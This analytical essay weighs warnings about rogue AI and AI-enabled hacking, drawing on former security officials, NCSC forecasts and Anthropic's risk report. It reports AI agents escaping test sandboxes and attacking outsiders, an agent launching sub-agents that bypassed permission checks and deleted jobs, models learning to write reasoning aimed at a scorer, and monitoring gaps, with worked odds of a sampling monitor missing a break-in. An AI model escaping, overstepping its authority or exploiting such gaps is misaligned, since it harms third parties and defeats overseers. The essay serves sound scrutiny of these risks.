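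The complaint about remedies is weaker than the one about evidence. A person can recognise a danger without knowing what to do about it, and Coxon did ask other lab researchers to call for different conditions. As for evidence, he may have had no incriminating emails to publish if he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. But his claim was about how competition would later affect the company, and the public has only his judgement as support for it.

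In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow type of agent, which has hacking tools and few safeguards and runs for days without supervision. He proposes that the labs stop developing such agents, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue. His description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face well. But he also assumes that Hubinger was talking about such agents, when Hubinger had said he was worried about later systems.

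In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball objects to how readily people accepted the claims. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off a political scramble, and blames a widespread assumption that the people who make a technology must know best. He thinks the industry has taught the public to see AI as the work of geniuses and its progress as a law of nature, so critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing over probabilities. He is right that training language models doesn't make someone an expert on human extinction. But his argument mostly explains why people believed Hubinger, and doesn't settle whether Hubinger was wrong.

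Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers and examined the assumptions behind such claims. Many of the papers calculated probabilities. One speculated that a particular type of AI could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05%, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. The reviewers think such figures have an "aura of perceived objectivity" and make their authors seem able to predict the future.

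They found that many papers assumed AI would keep improving until it matched or surpassed people, without defining the general intelligence it was supposed to reach. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that this would require. One exception in their collection, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, argues that research gets harder as it advances and that physical limits will eventually slow the growth of computing power.

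Hubinger's short post has some of these faults, since it doesn't define superintelligence or say what building one would take. Pachocki's essay has fewer, because it discusses computing power at length and makes its predictions conditional on AI development continuing on its current path. But Bareis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that extinction scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures. Finding bad arguments for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion implausible, and their method can't estimate how likely extinction is.

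### The charge of self-interest

Many critics think the labs profit from frightening people. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public when Hubinger posted, and some people took his post for marketing, reasoning that a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used that phrase to describe Amodei's November proposals.

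The marketing theory fits Hubinger's post badly. He said his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build. Investors would not normally find that attractive, and opposing lawyers could quote it. Hinton and others had also been giving similar estimates for years. The theory is more convincing for executives, who have more to gain and choose their words more carefully. When Anthropic suggested a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down".

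In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but thinks the worry comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, and to put outside evaluators inside every frontier lab. Karpf raises the problem of regulatory capture by asking who would pay these evaluators. If the industry's funders did, the evaluators would depend on the companies they were checking, and if they earned far less than the lab employees around them, they would soon apply for jobs at the labs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited. This strong objection to the proposal holds whether or not Amodei is sincere.

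OpenAI's lobbying complicates the accusation that AI labs want rules to keep out smaller rivals. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company with that aim might welcome expensive audits. OpenAI's lobbying looks more like an ordinary company's reluctance to be regulated, though it also makes the company's public calls for restraint harder to believe.

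The campaign group AlgorithmWatch charges that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning in a speech, and a few months later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

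These events show that the warnings were convenient for the companies, but not that the companies made them for that purpose. Kayser-Bril thinks executives are more likely to have noticed how well the story worked than to have planned it. The distraction argument also fits September 2026 less well than 2023. According to Lichtenberg, by the time Coxon posted, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. Fear of extinction added to complaints about electricity bills and jobs rather than replacing them, although these issues could still compete for politicians' limited time.

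A warning can be true even if the speaker has a motive to give it, but the motive makes it weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose an executive who fears extinction has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and one who doesn't fear it has a 60% chance of saying the same thing because the subject attracts investors. A listener who was 50% confident that the executive was afraid should be only 60% confident after hearing the warning. Now suppose 10% of frightened researchers resign in protest, but only 0.5% of unafraid ones do. If the listener was also 50% confident that a researcher was afraid, a resignation should raise that confidence to about 95%.

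These invented figures concern only the speaker's sincerity. Motive matters much less when outsiders can inspect the evidence. Anthropic gained publicity from announcing a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, but programmers could read the faulty code. A listener given a bare estimate of 10% must rely almost entirely on the speaker's honesty and judgement.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a potentially large sum. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still has equity in OpenAI, but he accused that company too.

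The worry is not confined to people whose employers might benefit from it. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Ball reports that he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Hinton's view is still a guess, though, and LeCun, another eminent AI scientist, disagrees with him. LeCun runs an AI company, so sceptics can have commercial interests too.

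Paul Christiano, a pioneer of alignment research, is harder to count as an outsider because he joined OpenAI's board in September. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November he called for a pause and said that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. In calling for a pause, he was at least arguing against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest.

The best evidence of a company's sincerity is Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's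 alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to run it elsewhere. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The price should have fallen if the delay had looked very expensive, although shares move for many reasons and Anthropic's had been volatile. Karpf said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the share sale, and Anthropic announced the delay only after the sale.

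The delay would also do little to reduce the danger. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A slowdown that long would probably require international coordination, because America's lead over China is far shorter. One lab's pause has a limited effect when its rivals keep going and its own smaller-scale research continues. This limited effect is a reason not to treat the delay as a serious response to the risk Amodei describes, but it doesn't count against his sincerity, which depends on what Anthropic gave up.

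Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress and found it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants as a legal minimum would delay it by about four months. The effect is small because researchers could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. These results come from a simulation of something that has never happened, so they deserve some of the same caution as Hubinger's 10%.

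Some of the harshest criticism came from people who share Amodei's fears. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposals to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

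## How former and serving agency heads judge the warnings

Lab staff know the models best, but people who have run national security agencies know more about attackers and have had to decide which frightening warnings to act on. These agency heads disagree about AI. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), rejected Amodei's forecast about the internet but was also scathing about how the labs run their tests. Richard Moore, who led the foreign intelligence service MI6, wants AI development slowed.

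| Former official | Office | Claim addressed | What they asked for | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciaran Martin | First chief executive of the NCSC | A swarm could take over the internet | An attack path | Not a credible warning |
| Ciaran Martin | As above | Agents escaped during tests | Monitoring and human accountability | Real failures, wrongly lumped together |
| Richard Moore | Chief of MI6 | Models such as Mythos 5 can hack extremely well | Time for governments and businesses to respond | Slow development down |
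| Jen Easterly | Director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | AI did most of the work in a 2025 spying campaign | Details of what the AI did and how reliably | Welcome disclosure, too little detail |

Martin is a professor at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, according to Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin*. After leaving government in 2020, he joined Paladin Capital, an American firm that invests in cybersecurity companies. In January 2026, Easterly became chief executive of RSAC, which runs one of the security industry's largest conferences. Fear of AI helps sell security products, so these ties give neither an obvious reason to understate the danger. Some former heads have closer ties to the labs. Paul Nakasone, who led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

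### Ciaran Martin on unwatched tests

Martin dismissed Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover because it lacked an attack path, but he does not dismiss AI in general. In 2025 he told Computer Weekly that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders. In August 2026, a month before the forecast, he took that summer's incidents seriously but objected, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, to how people described them.

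He argued that people were treating the incidents as a single phenomenon, although the failures differed. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of their sandbox. Anthropic and Meta had each connected their agents to the internet by mistake, and Meta's model then exploited a flaw at another company. AISI had turned on internet access deliberately. Anyone who counts all of these as "escapes" will learn little about how to prevent the next one, because the failures need different fixes. OpenAI needed a stronger sandbox, Anthropic and Meta needed someone to check that the connection was off, and AISI needed a better reason for turning it on.

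In Martin's view, the cases all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Unlike the other fixes, monitoring doesn't require testers to guess in advance which safeguard will fail. At AISI, agents acted against outsiders for up to three days before anyone noticed. Monitoring the exercise itself might have cut that to an hour or two.

His diagnosis is a little too simple in OpenAI's case, because staff there investigated an alert two weeks before the attack and advised that the test could continue. So a monitor is useful only if the person who receives the alert understands it and has the authority to stop the test.

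His two positions conflict somewhat. He faulted Amodei for assuming a world without monitoring, but he had just complained that leading AI developers and a government institute were running dangerous tests without it. Amodei's assumption is therefore fairly accurate for the places where a rogue swarm would probably start, but much less plausible for the wider internet, where network operators, cloud companies and police forces look for large botnets.

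Martin doesn't want governments to rush out a law after every incident. He thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability, which would make it easier for victims to sue for their losses, may deal with the failures in testing. He says the larger problem is who answers for agents once businesses release them into general use. Humans create the agents and give them tasks, so "people have to take responsibility for that."

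He names two groups without saying how to divide responsibility between them. For example, a travel company might tell an AI agent to find the cheapest hotel rooms, and the agent might log in to a hotel's booking system with a password it found online. The travel company set the task and the lab trained the model that chose the method, but neither asked for a break-in. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the harm. With each incident that becomes public, a lab will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have, and so, probably, will its business customers.

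The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the British government will consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees with Ciaran Martin about who is to blame. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American, and she thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind each incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, is less sure that the labs know how to fix the problem. They have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to stop their models from behaving like this, he said, "and they still can't do it". If he is right, liability would make labs watch their agents more closely and pay for the damage, but they still wouldn't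 know how to train agents that stay within their instructions.

Later evidence gives some support to Martin's emphasis on ordinary controls. By late September, Google had joined the companies whose models had reached real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. A company that protects its passwords properly is safer from such agents, as it is from human intruders.

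### Richard Moore's case for slowing down

Moore led MI6 until 2025. MI6 recruits spies abroad and doesn't defend British networks, so he has less authority than Martin on computer security, though he probably knows more about how rival states behave. At Risk Live, a conference for financial risk managers, he said governments and businesses needed time to deal with models such as Anthropic's Mythos 5 that could act like super-powered hackers. *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown* quotes him as saying, "We have got to find a way of slowing things down just enough".

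The factual part of this has reasonable support. In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Mythos took over a simulated company network from start to finish, although nobody was defending it. Moore also needs less evidence than Amodei does, because he is making a smaller claim. A model that hacks well would be dangerous in the hands of a hostile intelligence service even if no AI agent ever disobeyed an instruction.

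Moore stressed that the problem went beyond Anthropic. OpenAI was "in this space", he said, and Chinese models would be "in exactly the same space". If so, restricting one company's product can't contain the danger, and the slowdown he proposed would be harder to carry out. If only Western labs slowed down, defenders would gain time only until a Chinese lab built something equivalent. The slowdown would have to be shorter than the Western lead, or China would have to take part.

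How much is "just enough" depends largely on what defenders do with the time. If AI finds so many flaws that a hospital has 130 security updates to install each month, and its staff can test and install only 100, the backlog grows by 30 a month. If a slowdown in AI then holds the number of updates at 130, while the hospital hires enough people to handle 10 more each month than the month before, the backlog peaks at 60 and is gone after seven months.

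If the hospital hires nobody, the backlog reaches 210 in the same seven months and keeps growing if the slowdown is extended. If the hospital hires but AI doesn't slow down, and the number of updates also rises by 10 a month, the backlog again reaches 210. The figures are invented, but in this example the hospital catches up only if AI slows down and someone pays for better defence. The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would not have been long enough.

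### Why the former heads reach different conclusions

Much of the disagreement arises because Martin was judging claims about agents that get out of control, while Moore was judging claims about models that make hacking easier. Slowing development would not by itself have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI already had the research model and was testing it without watching what it did. Monitoring at American labs, however thorough, would not stop a foreign intelligence service that ran its own model on its own computers.

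A government could therefore accept both arguments, but they would conflict over legislation. Companies that slow down voluntarily risk losing business to those that don't, so a lasting slowdown would almost certainly need a law, and perhaps a treaty. Martin's caution about legislating after each incident is a reason to take longer over such a law, while Moore's main argument is that time is short.

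Easterly's complaint is narrower than Martin's because it concerns the 2025 spying campaign, and a lab with complete logs can answer questions about past events. Martin had to ask for an attack path because logs can't answer questions about a future takeover of the internet.

Former heads can speak more freely than their successors. Martin, for example, criticised both the labs and AISI, a government body, for testing agents without monitoring them. But former heads have generally lost access to secret reporting, which serving officials still see but mostly cannot publish.

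### The Five Eyes warning and the August statement

The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In a rare joint statement on 22 June 2026, its agencies warned that advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk for businesses and governments over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Regan reported a more alarming version the next day, in which models that could overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were only months away.

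These forecasts are very different. A small increase in attacks would be enough to fulfill the law firm's version, while Regan's would require models of a kind that nobody had yet demonstrated against well-defended targets. The agencies' best-known line, "The timeline is not years, it is months", is consistent with either. Three months later, Alexander Martin wrote that the nature of the "fundamental transformation" the agencies expected was still unclear. The agencies' claim about the present, that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, has better support in the cases that Google and Anthropic published in September.

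On 4 August, the day AISI disclosed its agents' behaviour, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that unsanctioned actions and "human-like deceptive behaviour" by frontier models were a serious reminder of the risks. He said developers and users needed real-time oversight and a plan for the unexpected, because detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough. Ciaran Martin was saying something similar that week. But UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* points out that the NCSC did not discuss individual cases. One of those cases came from AISI, another British government body. The NCSC is the country's main authority on computer security, and a frank account from it of AISI's mistakes would have been useful to other testers.

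The NCSC gave organisations interim advice on running agents safely, including a means of emergency shutdown, while it worked on formal guidance, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*.

### What "highly likely" means

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to judge than most because they use a fixed vocabulary. British intelligence analysts share a "probability yardstick", in which "unlikely" means about 25 to 35%, "a realistic possibility" 40 to 50%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%. The yardstick deliberately leaves gaps between the ranges because analysts can rarely tell 77% from 80%. The government office that maintains it grew out of the inquiry into Britain's mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons, which officials had presented with more certainty than their sources justified.

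| NCSC judgement | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| By 2028, a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure involves AI-powered malware | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| By 2028, attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI increases attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely | 80–90% |
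| AI fundamentally changes attackers' goals | Unlikely | 25–35% |

The forecasts about ransomware and states come from the NCSC's annual review, published on 3 November, which Constantin (2026) reports on in *NCSC annual review*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the forecast about old technology in a June lecture that RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes. The judgements on efficiency and goals are in the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

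Every row concerns people who use AI. None gives a probability that AI will attack anyone on its own initiative, so none of these judgements supports Amodei's forecast about a rogue swarm. AISI made the clearest official comment on that danger. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* quotes AISI's view that harm may arise when agents act "beyond their authorised scope", as well as when people misuse them. AISI called this "a shift in the risk landscape" but did not quantify it.

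The ransomware forecast sounds dramatic, but it would take very little to fulfil it. Horne said in June that the NCSC had managed 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May, as Computer Weekly reported. At that rate there would be 960 in two years. If only one in 500 of them were a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be

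1 − (499/500)⁹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.85,

which is in the middle of the "highly likely" range. The NCSC could therefore be right even if AI played no part in almost all attacks. Its forecast also depends on what counts as AI-powered. A criminal who asks a chatbot to tidy up some code might qualify under a loose definition.

The NCSC is more precise about dangers that don't involve AI. In one case study in the review, it identifies the attacker, the target and the likely result, which make up most of a threat model. The case is an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025, which Britain and the EU blamed on a named unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. If the attack had worked, 500,000 people could have lost power.

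Much of the evidence for the forecasts is secret. The NCSC says its assessment of the period to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public material. Readers can't tell how much weight each source carries. In that respect they are no better placed than readers of Anthropic's 2025 report, although the NCSC, unlike Anthropic, doesn't sell an AI model.

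But they can compare old forecasts with events. In a 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027. In November 2026 Google reported what it considered the first fully automated attack by AI, though someone had built and launched the system. Whether that counts against the NCSC depends on what "fully automated" and "advanced" mean. Even if it does, "unlikely" means a probability of 25 to 35%, so events given that rating should happen about three times in ten. The fair test would be to score all the NCSC's dated judgements together, which is possible because it uses the yardstick consistently.

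### Record patches without a matching rise in attacks

If AI is helping attackers as much as officials expect, the number of attacks should rise. In September Alexander Martin reported that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since the Five Eyes warning, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later the number of fixes had increased further. Horne said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the team behind the core of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting flaws.

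The patch figures may overstate the danger somewhat. Since 2024 the kernel's maintainers have assigned a public vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, so many of the thousand may be useless to an attacker.

The NCSC's own figures don't show a surge in attacks either. Constantin reports that the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to 31 August 2026 and rated 80 incidents as nationally significant. Its previous annual review had listed 204. Unless the NCSC changed how it classifies incidents, the number of serious ones fell by about 60% in a year when AI models became much better at hacking. This doesn't show that AI made Britain safer, because more than half of the year had passed before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and victims don't report every attack. But anyone who believed that capable models would immediately cause a wave of serious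 attacks should have expected a higher number.

Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Horne's explanation is that AI exposes weaknesses organisations have tolerated for decades, rather than creating new kinds of attack. He described those organisations as doing "tech on the cheap" in The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

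The gap between patches and attacks has at least two possible explanations. Defenders may have got to the flaws first, which is what Anthropic hoped for when it gave Mythos to selected companies. Or attackers may be slower to adopt new tools, in which case the rise in attacks is still to come. The record number of patches could even contribute to that rise, since an attacker can study a patch to find the flaw it repairs, as the system Google found in November did, and then target organisations that haven't installed it. Few hospitals can install a patch in minutes, yet Horne said in April that the time available for critical patches was "coming down to minutes", according to Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026).

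NCSC officials differ in emphasis. In September Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker's program can detect when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware makes contact. Successful defence often looks like nothing happening, so an automated defender gets no such signal. Mistakes also do defenders more harm. An attacker can retry a failed attack, but a faulty firewall rule can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action.

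In the November review, by contrast, the NCSC wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their systems and can change them. Both views can be correct, because defenders may know their systems better than attackers do but still be unable to afford better security. The NCSC added that defenders would need investment and discipline to benefit from their advantage, and Chismon advised organisations to keep improving their security in traditional ways while better automated defences were developed.

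Officials have an interest in frightening forecasts, which help to justify spending on cyber defence. The NCSC is setting up a £70 million centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and the government has given £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive agents. But a pilot project has already found "hundreds of potential security issues" in government systems, some of them critical, so the money may be well spent even if the forecasts are wrong.

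Horne also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the yardstick, but the claim is testable. If the NCSC keeps its definitions, more than 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2027 would be a good sign that he was right. Another year with about 80 would suggest that his warning was at least premature. In early December, Peter Haigh made a stronger claim for the NCSC about AI's abilities, describing a "major step change" in what it could do offensively. The incident count will be better evidence of whether attackers have used those abilities.

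### The MI6 chief's speech

Blaise Metreweli, who succeeded Moore at MI6 and previously ran its technology branch, told the Doha Forum on 5 December that AI posed a genuine danger and that countries should get ready for "broad, complex cyber disruption". ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) also reports her concern about human misuse of AI by "rogue actors", who might use it to develop chemical or biological weapons, or to attack infrastructure and the encryption on which the world economy depends.

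Metreweli also warned of a danger that doesn't depend on a malicious person. She said that, with "imminent recursive self-improvement", the world needed mechanisms to stop AI's abilities from growing beyond human control. This is much closer to the labs' warnings than anything in the NCSC's published probabilities. It is also a bold statement, since OpenAI's own figures from August indicated that its researchers still did nearly all of the high-level planning. Metreweli didn't say what "imminent" meant or how confident MI6 was.

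MI6 may have secret evidence from abroad, for example about Chinese laboratories. But its head also said "we're with the labs", so MI6 may have learned about self-improvement from the companies that had been warning about it publicly. If so, her speech would not independently support their claim. A reader who heard the claim from Pachocki, Amodei and the head of MI6 might count three sources when there were only two.

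Her remedies are milder than Moore's. She asked developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep humans involved in all key decisions. She also said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement. Published reports of the speech include no call for a slowdown. Like Moore, though, she thinks no country can deal with the problem alone, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

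### The Senate hearing on rogue AI

American senators heard from a different mix of people. On 30 September a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on AI agents that attack. According to Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026), the witnesses included:

- Chris Painter, president of METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face (he is not the former American cyber diplomat of the same name)
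- Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research
- Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University
- Kurt Gaudette, a senior vice-president of Dragos, a company that protects industrial control systems

Gaudette's presence partly answered Rob T. Lee's complaint about the lack of security professionals at the senators' earlier briefing. His company's field matters because an attack on a power station or water plant has to get past specialised equipment as well as office computers. Painter and Hobbhahn knew far more about how agents behave, and Ohm could address the question Ciaran Martin had raised in August about who should be responsible for agents.

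## What the labs disclose and what they hold back

Before its president testified to the Senate, METR had read OpenAI's transcripts, but most people who judge the labs' warnings can read only what the labs publish. The most detailed publication is the 186-page risk report that Anthropic released on 14 August 2026, in which the company assesses how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans to issue such a report every three to six months and to cover all its models, including those it doesn't sell.

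### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic rates four threats. The closest to rogue AI is "misalignment in high-stakes settings", in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might falsify safety research results. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including a model copying itself out of the lab and running on its own.

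The ratings have changed since February, when the company published Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026):

| Threat | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Very low | Low, with reduced confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later corrected to low) | Low |
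| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, knows of no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low", so readers can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger from misalignment has risen by 10% or tenfold. British intelligence analysts, by contrast, attach a range of probabilities to a word such as "unlikely".

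Anthropic breaks down its estimate of the risk from new biological weapons into figures that critics can dispute, which it does not do for its misalignment rating. It puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to build such a weapon at 1 to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5 to 20% per decade. For one group, the product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade. Ten such groups would give roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the range of estimates that Anthropic cites. Because the figures are separate, Mowshowitz can identify the several he thinks are too low.

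Anthropic attributed the higher misalignment rating to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's commentary on the report, identifies AISI's July tests as the main cause. Anthropic had not yet read AISI's transcripts and thought its own arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, but it raised the rating as a precaution. Mowshowitz is inclined to call the risk medium.

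Anthropic's risk report discusses hacking throughout but gives it no chapter or rating of its own. A month later Amodei warned that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within a year. The two documents are compatible, because Anthropic was assessing the models it had by 15 July and Amodei was forecasting what later ones could do. But the risk report contains little of the evidence behind his forecast.

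### The evidence for a low rating

Anthropic's case depends heavily on the claim that its models can't do much in secret. In tests, they are bad at disguising their actions and at complicated reasoning that they don't write down. A model with dangerous aims would therefore probably have left traces, and Anthropic's staff or monitoring software would probably have noticed them.

Some of Anthropic's disclosures weaken this argument. Faults in its training process exposed part of a model's chain of thought to the system that scores its work, which can teach the model to write reasoning that earns a higher score. The exposure occurred in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. Anthropic believes it made Mythos Preview's reasoning less useful for monitoring.

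The monitoring also has large gaps. One monitor covers 25% of the exchanges in which common coding agents might do something with real consequences, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. According to the commentary, the incidents that led to the higher rating all happened in this less-monitored traffic. This presumably applies only to Anthropic's own cases, since AISI ran its own tests.

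If a model makes 50 exchanges during a break-in, the chance that a monitor sampling 0.2% of them reads at least one is

1 − 0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.10.

With 500 exchanges, the chance is about 63%. The monitor then has to detect that something is wrong. A second stage removes most of the false alarms, but in two cases it also removed more than half of the real alarms. Researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week.

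One episode happened outside this system because Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's AI use. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

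The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls a different disclosure the most serious. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from the about 50,000 contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no worrying misuse.

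A company that wanted only to look safe would have left much of this out. But Anthropic calls the failures a "representative sample", so readers don't know how many others there were.

### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic admits there are simple ways to disable its monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version. It wants to keep them out of search engines and out of the text used to train future models, partly so that its own models don't learn them.

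Anthropic also lists ten controls that protect its models' weights, but blacks out caveats on six of them without identifying which six. One of the ten limits how fast data can leave the network. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying a 500-gigabyte model would take nearly six days, and staff would have time to notice. If a caveat exempted some machines, a thief could copy the model from those machines much faster, leaving staff less time to notice. Anthropic does disclose that its protections are not designed to stop the most capable state hackers.

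At least one section appears to be missing altogether. Mowshowitz worries that it might describe something worse than the failures Anthropic published. The February report also had an appendix with even its title removed.

In a risk report from April 2026, Anthropic gave two general reasons for redaction: the text would help people misuse AI, or it would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Readers can't check whether either reason applies to a hidden passage. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) dealt with this by showing METR all the hidden text and asking whether the redactions were appropriate.

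METR's reviewers saw a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February report. They also received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research.

The August report had less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review but did not. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. That is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic had found the worst known weaknesses itself and was keeping them secret.

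### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie most of their safety disclosures to individual models. Each company has a framework that lists the dangerous abilities it watches for, and each publishes test results alongside its models. Both frameworks treat hacking as a separate category, which makes them better than Anthropic's in that respect. In August, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model over cyber concerns. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of its kind.

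The labs have sometimes published safety documents late or not at all. According to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the safety results, and OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1.

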